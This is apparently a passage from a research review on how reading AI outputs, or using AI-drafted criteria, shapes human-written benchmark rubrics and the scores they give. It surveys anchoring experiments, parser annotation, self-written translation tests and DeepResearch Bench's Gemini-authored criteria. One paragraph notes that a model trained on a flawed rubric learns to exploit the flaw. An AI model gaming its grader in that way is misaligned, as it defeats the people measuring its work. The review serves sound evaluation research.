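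Szymanski and colleagues accept that people's criteria drift after they read outputs, but question how much of that drift is genuine. They compare it to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. People who had already written criteria from professional knowledge may have changed their minds about what matters because of the three answers they read. If everyone reads the same answers, their views may shift in the same direction, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the criteria are sound.

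The criteria on diets show how this could affect a score. The dietitian who objected to the paleo diet and carb cycling also had a criterion against "specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting". If all of these criteria stay on the list, an answer that recommends the paleo diet arguably fails twice, while one that recommends a ketogenic diet fails only once. The dietitian had learned something real about how models go wrong, but the extra penalty applies only to the mistake that one answer happened to contain. A single criterion covering all such diets would keep the lesson without the double penalty.

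In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024) observed a different kind of overfitting. Fifteen practitioners at IBM used a tool to write criteria for summaries, emails and answers from a company help system, and ran 131 evaluations with AI judges. When they graded one output at a time, the most common change was to make a criterion's definition more specific (37% of changes). Some of the resulting criteria were very narrow. One participant's criterion required a good summary to describe a dress worn by the actress Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. Ashktorab and colleagues object that such criteria don't generalize beyond a single article.

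That objection matters less for the benchmarks discussed here, because they usually have a separate rubric for each task. A task-specific rubric needs to work for other answers to the same question, including answers from systems that the rubric's author has not seen. If the task is to summarize that one article, a good summary may need to include the price of the dress, so a criterion requiring it could apply to those other answers too. A criterion copied from one answer's layout could fail to fit them.

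Some of the IBM participants also changed their expected verdicts after an AI judge's explanation convinced them. One said the judge had been more accurate than they were on their own measure of faithfulness and had helped them find gaps in their assessment. These changes may have been improvements, but the study measured only whether the person and the judge agreed, so its results don't show whether the judge corrected participants or only persuaded them.

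Classroom grading offers precedents for writing criteria both before and after reading the work. Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update their rubrics as they find common errors in students' work. Szymanski and colleagues cite long-standing advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work, so that the work does not influence the standard. A teacher can do both by writing the rubric first, revising it later and regrading everyone. Szymanski and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage workflow for experts.

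The disagreement comes partly from evaluations having different purposes. EvalGen's participants were checking one application. If the owner of a tweet-reading product decides that two proper nouns out of three are good enough, loosening the criterion is a reasonable business decision, and it hardly matters that one model's behavior prompted it. In a benchmark, the same change could alter the ranking of models. The advice to look at outputs first can therefore be sound for the developer of a single product but risky for a benchmark author who reads only one system's answers.

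Reading outputs does not always change criteria much. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers drafted criteria and revised them with teaching experts in three 90-minute workshops. The experts made the criteria more descriptive before they saw any outputs. They then compared the chatbot's answers with an AI judge's ratings and often disagreed with the judge, but made only minor edits to the wording and scales. After trying the chatbot themselves, they made no major structural changes.

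The researchers attribute the small edits partly to the workshop's tools, which did not let the experts change a criterion and immediately see new scores. The type of criterion may also have mattered. The team wanted general standards for any conversation about teaching, and reading a single answer is less likely to prompt a new general standard than a new specific criterion, such as a detail about cereal.

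### What a second look would have changed anyway

None of these studies included a group that revised its criteria without seeing outputs. In the study of dietitians and teachers, the second phase lasted longer than the first, and the researchers asked people to refine their criteria or add more. Most people who reread their own list after a break would find something to add. Some of the 25.6 second-phase criteria per dietitian would therefore probably have appeared if the dietitians had spent the same 15 minutes with only the prompt. The criteria against the paleo diet and carb cycling probably came from the answers, since one answer recommended those diets. The source of a general request for clearer language is much harder to identify.

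The samples are also too small to estimate a typical effect for experts. The examples from five dietitians and five teachers are good evidence that a kind of revision happens, but not of how often it would happen among lawyers, engineers, or even other dietitians. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as understanding how people form criteria. Another limit is that the answers date from August 2024, and newer models will make different mistakes for experts to correct.

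The most important gap is that nobody measured how the revisions changed a system's score. Shankar and colleagues measured how well automatic checks matched each participant's own marks, but did not compare different models. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether criteria from different sources led to more reliable scores. They had answers from three systems, and criteria written before and after reading those answers, but did not grade the answers with the two sets of criteria. Doing so would have shown the exposure effect for each system, but measuring a differential effect would also require answers from a system that the dietitians had not read.

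The examples do not show even the direction of the effect. The rule about giving a verdict "right away" would raise the score of the answer that inspired it, while the rule against carb cycling would lower the score of the answer that recommended carb cycling. Szymanski and colleagues do not name the model behind either answer when describing them, so readers cannot tell which system would have gained or lost.

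## Controlled experiments on judgement after seeing a suggestion or a candidate

A controlled experiment compares people who saw a suggestion or a candidate before they judged with similar people who did not, so it can separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of taking a second look. Psychologists have run such experiments with job applicants, and researchers who study data labeling have run them with labels suggested by language models. There is much less work on rubrics.

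### Criteria chosen after meeting the candidates

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs usually associated with one sex, such as police chief. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, describe the main result as a shift in hiring criteria in favor of men. For example, people would see toughness as essential in a police chief if the man was tough, or communication if he was the better communicator. The applicants' gender changed what people thought the job required, but not how they perceived the applicants' characteristics. Similarly, a biased rubric can change a score even when every verdict is correct. People who adjusted their criteria this way also believed they were more objective, so asking rubric authors whether an answer influenced them may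 not reveal much.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, similarly concluded from six studies that people who were drawn to judge someone by their social group justified the choice with criteria more acceptable than group membership.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender. The original samples were small and a later replication failed, so the underlying effect is not dependable enough to make this a strong argument for writing rubrics before seeing the AI outputs.

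Tierney and colleagues ran a replication with a much larger sample, combining materials from the first of the 2005 studies and a 2007 follow-up. Scientists who forecast the result expected male evaluators to prefer the male candidate by 0.357 standard deviations. Male evaluators instead preferred the female candidate by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria, though participants who considered themselves especially objective shifted the criteria in favor of women. Uhlmann, also an author of the original work, co-authored the replication, so it probably didn't fail because the team misunderstood the original.

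The failed replication means that the 2005 result can't be treated as an established effect with a known direction. People may still fit criteria to candidates. Tierney and colleagues found some support for the idea that men who had taken part in similar studies were trying not to look sexist, and attitudes may also have changed in 15 years. The replication left out the commitment experiment, so the evidence for that remedy in hiring still comes from the original paper.

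Better evidence for committing first comes from a 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies comparing home care with day care. Some studies used random assignment and others used statistical matching. Before they learned the results, some participants were asked which method they considered more valid. Participants who had not committed to a method rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Committing to a method first eliminated this bias, as Ebersole had predicted in a preregistered plan.

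The result applies most directly to a rubric author who already expects one company's model to be the best. It is less informative about an author who has no favorite and reads one persuasive answer, because the bias in Ebersole's study came from people's earlier beliefs. His participants also chose between two methods he had named for them, while a rubric author has to think of the criteria before choosing between them. Committing early does not help with a criterion the author has forgotten.

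### How far a suggested label moves people

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or draft on a later judgement. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, so the difference was an error. The effect of an AI suggestion is harder to interpret because the suggestion may be right, and someone who moves toward it may be learning something.

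Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far people move toward suggested labels. They mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt and chose any that applied from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked without help. Others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the answer form. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B. Each of the 410 participants worked in only one condition, but the paper's main text does not state whether the researchers assigned them at random.

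The table shows the share of a model's labels that the annotators also applied. For the unaided group, the model is GPT-4, whose labels those annotators had not seen.

| Annotators who applied the label | No suggestions | Saw GPT-4's labels | Saw Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Majority votes by unaided annotators left out 60% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 13% to 19% for annotators who had seen them. On these averages, seeing the suggestions led a majority to accept roughly 70% to 80% of the labels that people would otherwise have omitted. The change was large enough to alter what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list found it in 19.

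Carelessness is not an obvious explanation. People with suggestions spent longer on each excerpt (an average of 66 to 91 seconds, compared with 54), although they also had to rate the suggestions. They did no worse on simple comprehension questions about the task. They also felt more confident, and some may have learned from the suggestions how to apply a complicated set of labels. The excerpts have no answer key, so the experiment cannot separate learning from anchoring, but it does show that much of the model's influence remained after human review.

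Seeing suggestions also makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret. Five annotators unanimously applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. Two experts who approve the same AI-drafted criterion may likewise agree because they both read the draft.

### Warnings, effort and expertise

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could count mistakes. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand to control the errors. After three opening tables, everyone checked seven more, four of which had wrong suggestions.

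Neither Beck and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues tested an explicit warning that the AI might be wrong, but both tested something related. Schroeder and colleagues told one group that the suggested labels came from AI, and a majority still accepted more than 80% of them. Beck and colleagues randomly gave some people three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, which made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. The researchers do not describe telling participants that the early suggestions were wrong, so some may not have noticed.

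A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work led them to reject fewer. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Experts reviewing an AI-drafted rubric could likewise reject fewer criteria, because keeping a criterion takes less work than rewriting it.

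People who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters, but Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so skeptical people may differ in other ways that make them better at checking tables. Also, fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey that measured their attitudes.

Expertise probably offers some protection when an error requires specialist knowledge. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with miscopied digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In another table the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right. An emissions accountant would presumably do much better on the last two. However, everyone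 in this experiment saw suggestions, so the figures do not show how many of these mistakes participants would have made without them.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) provides more direct evidence about experts. It is also the closest of these studies to rubric writing, because its experts, like rubric authors, had to decide what belonged on a list. It compares experts who listed the topics in a set of documents on their own with experts who did so with a list from a GPT model. The experts who saw the model's 22 topics used many of them, along with their definitions. The experts who worked alone included five topics they considered important that the model's list did not cover at all. An expert who relied on the model's list could therefore have missed these topics, just as a rubric author might omit a subject that an AI answer does not cover.

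The comparison used only four documents at this stage. The experts working alone also knew that the others would receive suggestions, which may have encouraged them to look for topics a model would miss. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that expertise is enough to prevent anchoring.

Suggestions can also help correct omissions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual project to label attributes of speakers. Annotators see a model's labels only after recording their own. In several cases the model found an example that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which belonged under the label "vegetarian". An expert reviewed the disputed cases and decided which labels were right. The project did not compare this order with showing the model's labels first, but it shows that experts can get help with omissions while still making their own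 judgement first.

### AI help with writing the rubric

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, ran a randomized experiment on rubric writing itself. They asked 36 people, nearly all of them students, to write one rubric for social media advertisements and another for student speeches. Everyone received feedback from an AI system built on GPT-4.1, but the kind of feedback differed between three groups of 12:

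- The general-comment group saw an overall score and a comment, and could ask for suggestions in a chat.
- The scores-only group saw separate scores for how well the criteria fitted the task, how clearly the performance levels differed, and how precise the wording was. They could use the chat too.
- The iRULER group could also click on a score to see the reason for it, or ask for a complete improved rubric and adopt it with one more click.

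The main outcome was the quality of the finished rubrics, which LLM judges scored out of 100. One judge scored the three qualities that the feedback covered, and the iRULER group averaged 86.3, compared with 79.7 for the scores-only group and 78.4 for the general-comment group. A second judge gave only an overall assessment and found a similar gap, with averages of 83.1, 77.4 and 76.8. The iRULER group scored significantly higher than each of the others on both measures.

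Some of the improvement in these scores may reflect how much AI text ended up in the rubrics, because the iRULER group could adopt text that a language model had written to satisfy the same standard that a language model later used to grade it. Bai and colleagues did not have experts score the rubrics. They did check the judges' essay scores against those of two experienced English tutors, and the overall scores agreed well.

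Even a perfect measure of rubric quality would not show whether a rubric favors an AI system. "Ends with a numbered list of next steps" is precise and easy to check, but it can still favor system A if the author copied it from A's answer. A vague rubric may not favor any system. Participants in the iRULER experiment did not read competing answers from AI systems, and Bai and colleagues did not use the rubrics to rank any systems. Every group received AI feedback, so the experiment compares ways of giving AI help and does not show what people would have written alone.

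The participants' comments do support the case for getting help. One said they noticed an overlap only because of the feedback. Another found that the AI's corrections made the text longer, so they had to reread and shorten it. In a separate trial, six people wrote a rubric and then immediately applied it to a piece of writing. One realized that their "organization" criterion also covered grammar and decided to limit it to structure. That trial had no comparison group, but the example shows how using a rubric can expose a flaw that is hard to see while writing the rubric.

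### From hiring and labels to rubrics

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned expert rubric authors to see or not see AI answers and then scored the systems with the resulting rubrics. Using the experiments above to estimate the effect of exposure requires assuming that people write rubrics in much the same way as they choose job criteria or label text.

Participants in the hiring experiments decided how much each quality mattered, which resembles one part of writing a rubric, setting the weights. But the experiments concerned preferences for men or women that participants might already have had. A rubric author may not know which system wrote an answer or care which system wins, and would then have less reason to bend the criteria. They could still come to value whatever a good answer happens to do well.

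The labeling experiments apply more closely to AI-drafted rubrics than to rubrics written after reading an answer that will be graded. In both the experiments and the editing of a drafted rubric, a model proposes a list and a person decides what to keep, so experts who edit a draft are very likely influenced by it at least slightly. An answer contains no criteria, so an author who reads one has to decide which of its features deserve a criterion.

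This difference can change the direction of the effect. Someone who rejects a suggested label usually ends up with the same labels as if they had never seen it. A rubric author who rejects something in an answer may write a new criterion against it, as the dietitian did after reading advice to try carb cycling. The labeling experiments can show people moving toward a model's output, but not penalizing it with a criterion they would not otherwise have written. Anyone who relied on these experiments alone would expect exposure to favor the system whose output the author saw, but correcting that output can put the system at a disadvantage.

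Omissions could have a larger effect in rubric writing. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could see all 20 labels, so they could not forget that one existed, but a rubric author starts without a list of possible criteria.

A change of 40 percentage points in the labels people accept does not translate into 40 points on a benchmark either, because the effect on a score also depends on how much weight the new criteria carry and which systems meet them, as in the worked model.

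## Measured scores when a system's own output shaped the standard

Some researchers have measured benchmark scores in evaluations where a system helped produce the standard later used to grade it. The clearest measurement is ten years old and comes from work on grammar in which people corrected a program's output. In newer cases, a language model wrote the whole test or all the criteria, and nobody edited what it wrote.

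### Correcting a parser's output

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. Many parsers link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, for example as subject or object. Researchers test a parser against a "gold standard" that people have approved. People often make that standard by correcting a program's output, which is faster than starting from nothing. In 1993, the builders of the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of analyzed English sentences, also found that correcting a program's word labels gave better and more consistent results than labeling by hand.

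In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether this method favors the program that supplied the draft. They made three gold standards for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For the first, one person analyzed each sentence by hand and another reviewed the result. For the other two, a person reviewed the output of a parser, Turbo for one and RBG for the other. The five annotators were MIT students with months of experience, and the researchers assigned their roles at random for each sentence. Reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected, which made it harder to accept a draft without checking it.

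The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser had both the right link and the right label.

| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored almost the same on the human draft, but each clearly outscored the other when it supplied the draft. With Turbo's draft, Turbo gained 6.9 points and RBG gained 2.8, a differential exposure effect of 4.1 points. With RBG's draft, the differential effect was 3.7 points in RBG's favor.

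These gains cannot come from a second look alone, as the dietitians' later criteria could, because every standard had a reviewer and only the source of the draft differed.

Some of the gains may have been deserved. For each sentence, the remaining annotator compared the standards wherever they disagreed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the human-drafted version in 58% to 64% of disagreements about links and labels. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had proposed it. So the advantage specific to one parser came largely from mistakes that reviewers let through, while many of the choices that the parsers shared were about as good as the human ones.

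This resembles editing an AI-drafted rubric more than it resembles the other ways AI output reaches a rubric author. But written guidelines settle most questions about how to analyze a sentence, while nothing similar settles what belongs in a rubric. An expert editing a rubric therefore has less to check the draft against and might be more easily influenced by it.

### Translation tests written by the models being tested

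In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested machine translation without a human editor. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all of which now have successors. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages in which models have had little training, such as Bemba, a language of Zambia. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text scored its translations.

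Each model ranked its own translations first. Across four languages, Claude gave its own an average rank of 1.12 out of 3, where 1 is best. On the tests that Gemini and GPT-4.1 wrote and scored, Claude's average ranks were 1.56 and 1.78.

These results mix two problems, because the same model wrote the test and judged the answers. To separate them, Xu and colleagues had an independent program score the translations. Claude's advantage on its own texts then shrank from 0.55 of a rank to 0.09, so most of it had come from the judging. GPT-4.1's advantage fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of it came from the texts. Xu and colleagues think each model writes in a narrow range of ways in these languages and translates that kind of text more easily. For example, about 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same phrases many times.

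Asking the model for a reference translation added another bias. When Gemini had to write an English translation along with each Bemba text, an error score for the translations fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Claude's score barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.9. Gemini's score probably fell because a model avoids writing what it can't translate well. A benchmark builder who asks a model for both a task and its reference answer could have the same problem.

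Gemini did not show this bias on its Kurdish texts, and in widely used languages all three models translated so well that there was little to measure. *Silencer* (2025), another study of model-written benchmarks, found that they underrated some models.

### Gemini as author, reference and judge

For rubrics, the extreme case is *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts in 22 fields supplied its 100 research tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. For each task, Gemini wrote weighted criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It then read the report under test next to a reference report and scored both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The reference reports came from Google's research agent, Gemini Deep Research, which was also one of the agents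 under test.

*ProfBench*, a competing benchmark, objects that no expert had checked the criteria. It claims a "pervasive bias" toward Gemini, whose agent scored at least 48.5 on every heading. It treats 50 as the maximum, which would make these scores 97% or higher.

The maximum is not 50, however. If $S$ is the weighted total for the report under test and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the total for the reference, the published score is

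$$100 \times \frac{S}{S+S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A score of 50 is a tie with the reference, and a better report scores higher. In April 2026, DeepResearch Bench listed an agent from Grep.ai at 56.09.

The correction makes Gemini's result less impressive. Its overall score of 48.88 means its reports earned roughly 96% as many points as the references. Since the same product wrote both within about a month, almost any fair judge would have scored them about equal. The score is therefore very weak evidence of how good Gemini's reports were. Only the other agents' scores are informative, because they show how far those agents fell short of Gemini.

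| Agent | Published score | Approximate points per 100 for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 96 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 89 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 73 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 67 |

*ProfBench* also exaggerates in calling Gemini "by far the best performing". OpenAI's agent was 1.9 points behind and scored slightly higher on instruction-following.

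On any one task, the formula gives a higher score to whichever report earns more points, regardless of who wrote the reference, so using Gemini's reports as references does not automatically put Gemini first. The reference could still distort the ranking if it affects the points themselves, for example if the judge gives more points to reports that contain what the reference contains. The criteria are a second risk because they may reward the kind of report that an agent built on Gemini tends to write, even though Gemini wrote them from the task alone and could not have copied anything from a particular report.

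### How much of the score could be real quality?

Du and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements on 50 of the tasks, all in Chinese. Three experts rated the four agents' reports on each task. The automatic grading agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (68.4%). The two features that look suspicious, the reference reports and the task-specific criteria, both brought the scores closer to the experts' judgements. Agreement fell to 66.6% without the reference reports and to 68.3% with one fixed list of criteria for all tasks.

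The correlation between the agents' average scores and the experts' averages was 0.995, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four agents. Based on the published averages, the correlation would still be about 0.98 if experts had rated Gemini and OpenAI equally and otherwise agreed with the benchmark. The correlation also depends on the judge, and was between 0.87 and 0.90 when DeepResearch Bench tried three newer models as judges in 2026.

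Other results suggest that Gemini's agent really was strong. Its reports contained an average of 111 citations that supported the accompanying claim, compared with 41 for OpenAI's agent. A smaller Gemini model counted these by checking the cited web pages, a method that depends less on taste than a rubric does. The grading also did not favor every Google system. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search scored 35.12, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search at 40.67.

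Other benchmarks provide a further check. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, collected results from earlier tests, including six others that graded research agents from all three of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Google's agent beat Perplexity's in all six and OpenAI's in four. Two of the six are especially relevant because their criteria did not start with Gemini:

- ResearchRubrics has criteria written by experts. On its broadest tasks, Google's agent met 56.5% of them and OpenAI's met 53.1%.
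- DeepResearch Bench II, a later benchmark from the same laboratory as the first, takes its criteria from articles by experts. On recall of information, OpenAI's agent led by 40.0 to 34.9.

Huang and colleagues warn that the tests used different versions of the agents and measured different things. Even so, Gemini's lead over Perplexity is probably mostly real, but its small lead over OpenAI could easily have disappeared if another author had written the criteria.

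Favoritism by the judge doesn't obviously explain that small lead either. Rao and Callison-Burch graded the two agents' answers to 65 expert-selected questions about AI research. Google's agent led by 0.69 to 0.62 with a Claude model as judge. With a Gemini model as judge, its lead was only 0.81 to 0.77, which could be due to chance. This comparison doesn't rule out bias in the criteria or the references.

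DeepResearch Bench replaced its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May 2026 because Google was about to withdraw the Gemini model. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73% of pairs. The reference reports stayed the same. An evaluation in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used the new judge but still compared every report with Gemini's from April 2025.

A more direct test would grade the same reports twice, each time with criteria and references from a different company's model. Du and colleagues came close when they replaced Gemini with other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They published how well each model agreed with experts, but not the scores it gave the agents.

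### Are model-written criteria as good as human ones?

Criteria can be poor without favoring any system. *RubricBench* measures how useful criteria are by asking judge models which of two answers people preferred. The judges use either a rubric they wrote themselves or one written by people, with everything else unchanged. They were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics.

According to the researchers, the gap arose because the models could check explicit instructions but often missed requirements that people infer. For example, someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents probably wants no jargon, even if they don't say so.

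This gap in quality does not measure how seeing AI output affects human authors. The human authors had not seen the candidate answers, and the models also wrote their rubrics from the instruction, so the comparison varies who wrote the rubric while keeping what they had read the same.

The gap may also be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the 1,147 pairs in *RubricBench* were chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least 50% longer. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right only 40.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some other pairs were included because judge models had reasoned badly about them, which makes a poor result for model-written rubrics more likely.

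The result still matters for experts who edit AI-drafted rubrics, because they have to notice any unstated requirements that the draft lacks.

### Building rubrics from responses on purpose

Seeing responses can also improve a rubric. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used responses to build rubrics for training a model rather than for ranking finished models. During training, the model writes answers, a grader scores them against a rubric, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. If the rubric is flawed, the model learns to exploit the flaw.

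In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Because this factor grows exponentially with the score, mistakes about which answers are best do far more damage than mistakes about which are worst. The researchers calculated that a grader that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can be almost as useful as a perfect one.

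A rubric written from the task alone is often weak at separating excellent answers from very good ones, because both may meet every criterion. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the task, read two answers, and add or refine criteria to capture the differences between them. In the longer version, GPT-4.1 repeated the refinement with the two answers that scored highest on the latest rubric. For the most varied set, the answers came from several strong models.

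They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The table shows how often the newly trained model won, and its scores on HealthBench and PRBench, whose criteria come from experts.

| How GPT-4.1 made the rubric | Health: wins | HealthBench score | Finance: wins | PRBench score |
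|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the task only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Plus one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Plus one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Plus four varied pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

The improvement from the first row to the last is substantial, but the win rates should be read with caution because GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that a mismatch between the rubric's standards and the judge's would not confuse the comparison, but a model could then win more often by learning preferences peculiar to GPT-4.1. Scores on the expert benchmarks, which provide a partial check, rose by 0.051 and 0.033, so at least some of the improvement held under standards that GPT-4.1 had not written. In the second row, however, the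 health win rate rose slightly while the HealthBench score fell.

The quality and variety of the answers both mattered. The good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the single great pair came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training the small model to imitate great answers produced win rates of 25.8% in health and 26.0% in finance, lower than the best rubrics achieved. The rubrics evidently conveyed what was good in those answers better than the answers themselves did.

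This is good evidence that reading responses can reveal criteria that the task alone does not suggest, at least when a model does the reading. It does not show that the resulting rubrics are fair to every system, because the experiment graded the small Qwen model, not the models whose answers had shaped the rubrics. A criterion that captures what separates two of Gemini's best answers could help train a Qwen model and still give Gemini an undeserved lead over Claude.

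## Ordering, blinding and separate roles in published benchmarks

Benchmark papers rarely measure how seeing AI outputs affects the rubrics experts write, but they usually describe how the experts worked. These descriptions are good evidence of which safeguards benchmark builders consider practical, and weaker evidence of what each expert actually did.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents on everyday and technical questions. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' advice on digital privacy, safety and security. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* introduced BusinessCaseBench, which has 615 questions from business school cases. The table compares their procedures with those of RubricBench, ProfBench and PRBench.

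| Benchmark | AI output the author saw, and when | AI tools | Who reviewed | Exposure that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | None while drafting; a check against model answers came later | Authors worked from the instruction alone | A senior reviewer merged two drafts | Changes after the check |
| ProfBench | None until a reviewer had approved the rubric | Banned at every stage | One or more reviewers, at each stage | Undeclared use; habits learned from grading earlier tasks |
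| ResearchRubrics | None as a source of criteria | Banned from writing or seeding criteria | A second expert, then a third | Reading AI answers without taking criteria from them |
| PRBench | Model replies in about 30% of conversations, before the rubric | Models wrote the earlier replies | A second expert in the field | Those replies, some from a graded model |
| HelpBench | Two models' answers, while drafting | A model could write the first draft | A second expert on the topic | Answers from graded models; AI-drafted criteria |
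| BusinessCaseBench | Checkers saw none until they had written their own rubrics | A pipeline wrote the rubrics used for scoring | Three annotators checked a sample | The pipeline's choice and wording of criteria |

### Writing before any answer arrives

For *RubricBench*, two annotators independently drafted a rubric from each instruction. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the criteria on which both annotators agreed. This keeps one person's quirks out of the rubric, but it can also remove a good criterion that only one annotator thought of.

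RubricBench introduced AI outputs at the end of the process. Its builders spot-checked rubrics for safety and reasoning tasks and tested criteria against held-out model outputs to check that they still separated good answers from bad ones. A reviewer may drop a criterion that every answer in such a test meets, even though another system's answer would have failed it. The risk is small here because RubricBench compares judges and rubric generators, not the systems that wrote the answers. A benchmark that ranks those systems would need to record every change made at this stage.

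In *ProfBench*, the same professional writes the task, writes the rubric and uses it to grade answers from three models (o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1). A reviewer must approve each stage before the next begins, so the rubric is finished by the time the professional receives the answers. The professional justifies each of the rubric's 15 to 60 criteria in writing, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. The full cycle took 10 to 20 hours per task.

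Grading can still influence an author's next rubric. ProfBench's 38 annotators wrote 80 tasks, so about 42 tasks came from someone who had already written at least one and may have spent hours grading AI answers by then. Those answers were to a different task, so this isn't exposure in the strict sense, but an author could get used to patterns that many models share, such as ending with a list of next steps, and later write criteria that reward them. Having someone else do the grading would prevent this.

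Sharma and colleagues set a narrower rule than ProfBench, barring their experts from using a model to write or suggest criteria. They explain that people who only check an AI-written rubric may anchor on it, and experiments by Schroeder and colleagues and by Berzak and colleagues support this concern. However, an author could follow this rule and still read an AI agent's report before starting to write. ProfBench's broader ban also leaves a gap, because authors may search the internet for supporting documents, and a page of search results can open with an AI-written summary.

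ResearchRubrics also divides the work among three people. One expert proposes a task and its criteria, a second comments until both are satisfied, and a third independently reviews the result and makes the final changes. This should catch many errors and omissions, but a reviewer cannot tell from a criterion's wording where the idea came from. The experts have strong technical backgrounds and know how to design tasks, but they need not be specialists in the subject, so they may have more to look up. Sharma and colleagues report that the process took over 2,800 hours of human work for 101 tasks, or about 28 hours each.

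### Reading AI output while writing

The exposure in PRBench is harder to remove because the model's earlier replies are part of the task in conversations with several turns (some have ten). The expert who writes criteria for the final answer has to read those replies, and so does the second expert who reviews and edits the rubric.

Akyürek and colleagues could have reduced the problem by asking people to write the earlier replies, or by using only models from families that they did not plan to grade. Instead, besides Mistral Medium, they graded GPT OSS 120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT OSS 20B, which had written some of the replies. The effect probably varies between conversations. A reply that only asks which state a client lives in gives much less idea of what a good answer looks like than a full legal analysis can.

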